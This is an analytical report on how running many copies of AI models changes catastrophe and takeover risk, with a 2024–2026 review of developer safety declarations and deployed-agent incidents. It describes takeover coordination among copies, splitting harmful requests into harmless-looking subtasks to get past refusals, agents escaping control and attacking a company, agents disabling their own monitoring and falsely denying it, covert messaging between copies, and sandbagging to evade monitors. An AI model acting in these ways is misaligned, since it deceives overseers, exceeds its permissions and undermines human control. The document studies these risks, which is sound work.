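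The 63% is only right if the attempts are independent, and copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the defences contain a hole this model can find. If the hole exists, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise every attempt fails. A single copy still has a 0.1% chance of success, but a thousand copies have only about a 1% chance of any success, because more attempts don't help if there is no hole.

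The average number of successes is one both with independent attempts and with shared weaknesses. With shared weaknesses, usually no copies succeed, but on rare occasions about a hundred do. That makes people safer from a theft that needs only one success. It could make them less safe from a takeover that needs fifty copies to succeed together, which would almost never happen if the attempts were independent.

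There is some evidence that repeated attempts by one model are far from independent. Greenblatt said that sampling a model 64 times and taking the most common answer brings fairly small gains. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, spending over a hundred times as much per task raised the score from about 75% to 85%. But the gains from taking the most common answer understate what an attacker gains from repetition, because an attacker needs only one right answer and a way to recognise it. With a break-in, it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked.

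Failed attempts can also alert defenders. If copies try one after another, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting them all shut down, one succeeds before the shutdown only about 9% of the time, however many copies there are. If they all try at once, the shutdown comes too late. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning together, much as a population may avoid hopeless revolts and then rise up suddenly. He guesses that people would get some warning signs but doubts that these would be enough to stop a takeover.

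### Parts that look harmless

Someone who wants a harmful task done can divide it into innocent-looking pieces and give them to different copies or models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of this. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an adversary can misuse a combination of models that are each safe. Srivastav and Zhang found that harmful requests were more likely to succeed when split into harmless subtasks. Even if one copy refuses the whole request in an evaluation, people may still be able to get the same help in pieces.

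Using many copies probably helps experts more than novices, because someone must know how to divide the task and combine the results. A novice would need a model to do that too, and the model might detect the purpose. So this route lowers the upper edge of the window most for people who already understand the job but lack the time or staff to do it.

### A network of specialists

Agents with different skills can also do things together that none of them can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. In their example of producing a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary.

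They expect economics to push in this direction, because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs and businesses will instead buy cheaper specialists and connect them through standard protocols. General ability could build up slowly as the network grows, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better system for assigning tasks. People might do some of the narrow jobs while the agents set the goals. This might go unnoticed, because no single developer would have built or tested the whole system.

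This is a problem for Mateusz's idea of relying on "spiked" models. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe requires at least 70 out of 100 in both hacking and persuasion. A model that scores 95 in hacking and 20 in persuasion is safe by that standard, and so is one with the opposite scores. But if the two work well together, the pair may reach 70 in both. So keeping each model within the safe region is not enough unless something also keeps the models from combining their skills.

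Tomašev and colleagues make an argument about the future and don't show that such a network already exists. How close today's agents are to forming one depends on how well they work in groups, which several teams have tested.

### What groups of agents did in experiments

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, such as a bank raising its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software. One program chose news articles, and those containing misinformation tended to get more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending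 them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 78% of it remained when the researchers left out the refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

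The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents emailed concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the code without looking for ethical problems.

The ethics gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Where the gap nearly closed, the teams' advantage on business goals nearly disappeared. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which couldn't follow the instructions for working in a team. The study measured willingness to do harm more than ability, and none of the tasks involved anything close to a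 catastrophe. Still, it is good evidence that testing one copy doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

Two studies of simpler interactions suggest the same. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that pressure to conform can drive a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can reverse models' individual preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size.

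Groups of agents often do the work worse than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures for *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), giving each the same tools and computing budget. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator.

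*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that self-organising teams of language models, unlike human teams, fail to make full use of their best member.

These drawbacks are reassuring about takeover, which probably looks more like the planning game than the financial analysis. But Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget fixed, so each added agent left less computing for the others. A company that adds chips along with copies can avoid that reduction. The result is therefore a good guide to dividing a fixed budget, but a weaker guide to what a thousand copies could do with a thousand times the budget.

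### Limits on chips

A new ability may be too expensive to copy widely at first. Greenblatt imagined an AI that could replace a research engineer for $10 million to $20 million of computing a year. A thousand of them would cost at least $10 billion a year. He estimated in early 2025 that all of OpenAI's computing was worth about $500,000 an hour, so a task that cost $100,000 would use a fifth of it for an hour. Research agents' experiments also need chips, and he guessed that they would get four-fifths of the computing available for research.

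An escaped AI would find it harder than its developer to run many copies of itself, because it would have to steal or rent chips, and a large population of copies uses a lot of electricity and costs a lot of money. Karnofsky thinks it could recruit people to rent servers for it. Even so, defenders could look for the hardware it needs.

The cost of running many copies protects people only for a while. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that runs a thousand copies today would run 13,000 equally capable ones in a year. The level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous can therefore fall even if models and defences stay the same, and a safety test that was sound at release can go out of date.

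### Which edge moves more

Running many copies also increases the amount of useful work a model can do, as it did with the nine agents that worked in parallel on alignment research. Enough copies of a weaker model can do transformative work, which lowers the window's lower edge. The window narrows only if the upper edge falls further than the lower one.

What many copies can achieve together depends heavily on how easily someone can tell success from failure. A thousand copies searching for software flaws can test each discovery by running it, so almost all of their work is useful. But if a thousand copies each write an alignment paper every week, and the company has 20 people who can each judge two papers a week, people can use only 40 of them. The other 960 add little until AI can judge papers reliably.

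For this reason, large numbers of copies probably make cyber attacks and faster capability research possible sooner than transformative alignment research. The copies also help cyber defence, though repairs may still be the bottleneck.

The effect of many copies on takeover risk is harder to predict, because larger numbers also make a plot harder to hide. If each of a thousand copies had an independent 0.1% chance of giving the plan away, the plan would stay secret only 37% of the time. But copies of one model are unlikely to act independently, so nearly all of them might keep the secret or nearly all might reveal it. Greenblatt thinks AIs could run large conspiracies more easily than people can, since they wouldn't have to recruit anyone they didn't trust. None of the experiments on teams measured how running more copies of a model changes both the capability each copy needs to be useful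 and the capability each needs to be dangerous.

### Whether official thresholds count copies

Most official thresholds account only indirectly, if at all, for how many people use a model and how many copies each person runs. The companies' thresholds for known weapons don't depend on either number.

The thresholds for AI research come closer to covering the danger from many copies. Anthropic's test of whether models could replace its research staff limits the models' cost but not their number, so a huge number of mediocre copies could meet it if they were cheap enough. Both companies' tests for the pace of progress measure what all the copies achieve together.

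California's law counts only harm from a single incident. If a thousand copies each stole $2 million in unrelated thefts, the total would be $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but each theft would be far below it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and how fast it rises. A developer could start by testing its own model in groups of different sizes. If one copy succeeds 1% of the time, ten copies working independently should produce at least one success in about 10% of trials, and a hundred copies in about 63%. If the rate for a hundred copies stays near 1%, the copies share the same weaknesses, and if it rises above 63%, they are helping one another. But group behaviour can change unpredictably with size, so a trial with a hundred copies may not predict how a hundred thousand would perform.

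## What developers declared and what deployed models did, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a safety report, or system card, with each major model. In it, the company says whether it judges that the model has reached the thresholds for weapons, cyber attack or AI research. Most of those thresholds don't account for how many copies run at once, but the cards are the best dated record of how close models have come to the window's upper edge.

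Companies made some declarations because they had found an ability, and others as a precaution because their tests couldn't rule one out. Nearly all the early declarations were precautions.

### Declarations from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats, cyber attack and autonomy. A month later it rated o1-preview, its first reasoning model, medium for biology, a level at which its rules still allowed release. Anthropic first switched on stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It hadn't found that the model could help a novice make a known weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and for cyber attack with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

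Early in this period, there was little evidence that AI was useful for research. In METR's RE-Bench tests of November 2024, AI agents beat human experts at research engineering when both had two hours, but experts with 32 hours scored twice as high as the agents. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI that improves programs, had cut training time for the company's Gemini models by 1%. A week before ChatGPT agent came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI.

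Anthropic and OpenAI became more certain of their models' dangers during 2026. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold for known weapons as likely crossed. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and the models before it no higher than High for cyber attack. In August, it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it confirmed that the model had reached that level in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

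AI research was the last area in which developers declared a threshold met. On 17 November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, hadn't crossed its AI research threshold, but it declared the threshold met that month anyway because of what it expected from future models.

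In the table, "not ruled out" marks a precaution and "found" marks a positive finding. A dash means the developer's position hadn't changed since its previous model. The last column gives the strongest evidence of research usefulness from around that date, and this evidence sometimes comes from another model.

| Date | Model | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Research usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
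| Aug–Sep 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-preview | Low, then medium | Low | Low | Agents ahead of experts at 2 hours, behind at 32 |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Ruled out | No threshold | Ruled out | As above |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons: not ruled out | No threshold | Ruled out | AlphaEvolve trims Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High: not ruled out | Below High | Below High | Programmers 19% slower with AI |
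| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | — | High: not ruled out | Below High | Early versions helped to debug its own training |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | No threshold | Ruled out, with difficulty | Half of 12-hour software tasks; 0.97 on the weak-teacher problem |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Known weapons: likely crossed | No threshold | Not crossed | Attack on HAWK, published in July |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | New weapons: not crossed, less clearly | No threshold | Not crossed | 50.3% on a test of standing in for Anthropic's researchers |
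| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | — | High | Below High | Saved two researchers about two weeks |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | — | No threshold | Not crossed | 1.12 times as efficient as experts at choosing experiments |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | — | Critical: found | Below High | OpenAI solves the Navier-Stokes problem |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | — | No threshold | Not crossed | Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as experts |
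| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | — | No threshold | Not crossed by this model | Two open problems in black-hole physics |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High: found | Critical: found | High: found | OpenAI's 706 results in one day in October |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol set up and ran Luna's post-training after a researcher gave it a loosely worded instruction. An OpenAI employee explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training, and that adapting it would otherwise have taken two researchers "maybe an extra two weeks". Anthropic reports that the 5.2 model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

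### The order and the gaps

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their first declarations in biology. OpenAI made its first cyber declaration a little under seven months after its biological one. It reached Critical in cyber seven months later and High in self-improvement, its first research declaration, two and a half months after that. The gap between the first biological and first research declarations was 16 months at OpenAI and about 18 months at Anthropic.

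Taken literally, this would mean that AI was dangerous in biology for well over a year before it could speed up research, so there was never a window. But the dates depend heavily on what counts as a crossing. If we measure from when Anthropic considered the threshold for known weapons likely crossed, the gap shrinks to seven months, from April to November 2026. If METR was also right to suspect that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold for research, the gap shrinks further, to about three months.

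The research thresholds also don't mark the window's lower edge, since a model can be very useful to researchers before it reaches them. Claude Opus 4.6 did good work on a specified alignment problem, and Anthropic released it two months before Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic thought had likely crossed the threshold for known weapons. Models may have become useful for that modest kind of help slightly before the first firm finding of danger, but they still can't replace the best researchers.

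### Why the dates mislead

The companies were more cautious about biology than about research. In 2025 they applied safeguards when they could not rule out the biological danger. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had produced a substantial speed-up, but less than the doubling that its research threshold requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If Anthropic had treated failure to rule out the danger as sufficient, as it did for Claude Opus 4, it would have declared the research threshold crossed in August, three months before it did.

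Others have disputed the research verdicts throughout the year. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the November verdict because METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

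Anthropic also changed the thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant actors. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A few weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the threshold. Under the old wording it plausibly had, which would put a second biological crossing in June. Anthropic may be right that the new wording fits the danger better, but the 2025 and 2026 cards aren't directly comparable because they use different thresholds.

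Models tend to become useful earlier than published measurements suggest, because companies test for danger before a release while researchers measure usefulness months afterwards. The attack on HAWK appeared in July, but the model that found it dates from April or earlier. In November 2026, METR published its finding of doubled progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the faster pace had begun about a year before outsiders could confirm it. Lorica notes that METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a larger role in the acceleration in late 2025.

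Finally, models have become too capable for many of the tests to measure. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in ability. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Anthropic's test of whether a model could stand in for its researchers isn't much more reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2.

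Companies have to use judgement to reach a verdict from tests like these. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for teams that had used the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the threshold for new weapons, but complained that the company hadn't specified what score would have changed its conclusion.

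### Agents that broke out of bounds

Models' behavior in use provides evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's choice of threshold. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, drew more attention. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July and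 attacked Hugging Face. The attack was serious enough that OpenAI and two independent firms each published a technical report on it.

Other incidents were closer to a nuisance. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum from mid-May onwards. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers then traced the agents to at least 12 more websites. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the agents were leaving one another messages on comment boards, against the instructions of the evaluation they were taking, and mostly hadn't hacked the sites. The agents did about as much damage as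 spam, but copies of a model had found a way to communicate that their developer hadn't given them.

As far as is known, the two cases OpenAI described on 20 October did little harm, but they bear more directly on takeover. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

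Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The split probably reflects how much each company had written up by then, since OpenAI had published 19 cases by October. Ranking the companies, or the months, by these counts would be a mistake.

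### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. As a result, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also delayed internal uses of Astra until they met its new safety rules. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed after that.

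OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI gains about one point in that time, and the real delay was smaller because other work continued. The pauses therefore did very little to extend AI's time inside the window. They gave the companies time to repair their containment, which raises the window's upper edge. They are also evidence that a developer will stop for a specific fault it has seen, though stopping for a danger nobody has seen yet would be harder.

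Anthropic also revised its assessment in September, rating the risk of catastrophe from misalignment for Mythos 5.1 as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents companies had disclosed.

### Attacks by people

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

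The most striking figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). That is a rise from under 7 a day to about 52. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator counts every breach by unauthorised access, so AI's share is unknown. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). This may be the gravest of the three warnings, though the targets were not necessarily damaged.

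No known attack in this wave comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The harm is spread across hundreds of ordinary break-ins, and it didn't depend on the most capable models, since many attackers used cheap open ones. If attacks like these added up to a catastrophe, the safeguards on Astra or Mythos would have done little to prevent it.

### Does the absence of a catastrophe place the edge ahead?

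No AI has caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence that every model so far has been below the upper edge of the window. How strong that evidence is depends on how long the record is and how likely a catastrophe would have been in that time if a model had been above that edge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 30% chance that a new model is above the edge, and that a world with such a model has a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. After three months without a catastrophe, the 30% should fall to 27%, and after 18 months to 15%. The best models have been available for far less than 18 months. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after offering them for three days. They stayed unavailable for most of the month. By 5 December the public had had Fable 5.2 for 26 days and GPT-6.2 Astra for 18. An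 individual would need months to make a biological weapon, so a few quiet weeks are almost no evidence about that danger.

Few people have had access to the most capable versions. Anthropic restricts Mythos to approved organisations, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5. The public record therefore can't show what would happen if everyone had these systems.

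Everyone else has used the models through safeguards. The upper edge of the window depends partly on defences, so little recorded harm is fair evidence about a protected model, but not about a stolen copy or a rival's model with weaker filters. The safeguards have also had gaps that weren't apparent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests about evading screening when its outer classifiers were off. The full set of safeguards blocked these requests throughout, and OpenAI fixed the problem before release, but an outside tester had to point out that one layer was missing.

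In a longer lapse, Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. The Next Web counts 133 million chats with contractors in which the biological filters were off. No catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that ordinary use rarely turns dangerous, because the contractors were doing paid work for the company and hardly any of them would have wanted a weapon.

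A lack of takeover incidents doesn't show whether an AI is unable or unwilling to take over, so METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence. METR thought that limits on ability did more than alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. If so, AI had not yet reached the upper edge of the window in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had to approve METR's text, though METR reports changing none of its conclusions. METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and attempts to hide its misbehaviour were so obvious, because a company that catches faults like these would probably catch worse ones. It warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might just have learned to avoid detection.

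OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitors and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI saw this behaviour in both models mostly because it had asked for it, so the results are more about what the models can do than what they choose to do. But the next round of training can change a model's choices. Anthropic says in its August report that one limit of its argument is that abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

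The absence of a mass-casualty attack is much stronger evidence about older models than about newer ones. People have had something like Claude Opus 4's ability since May 2025. Open-weight models trail the leading models by some months, so a similar ability has probably been available without dependable safeguards for much of that time. A year and a half without such an attack is evidence that this level of help isn't enough to make one likely. The models that developers placed above their higher thresholds in the autumn of 2026 have no comparable record.
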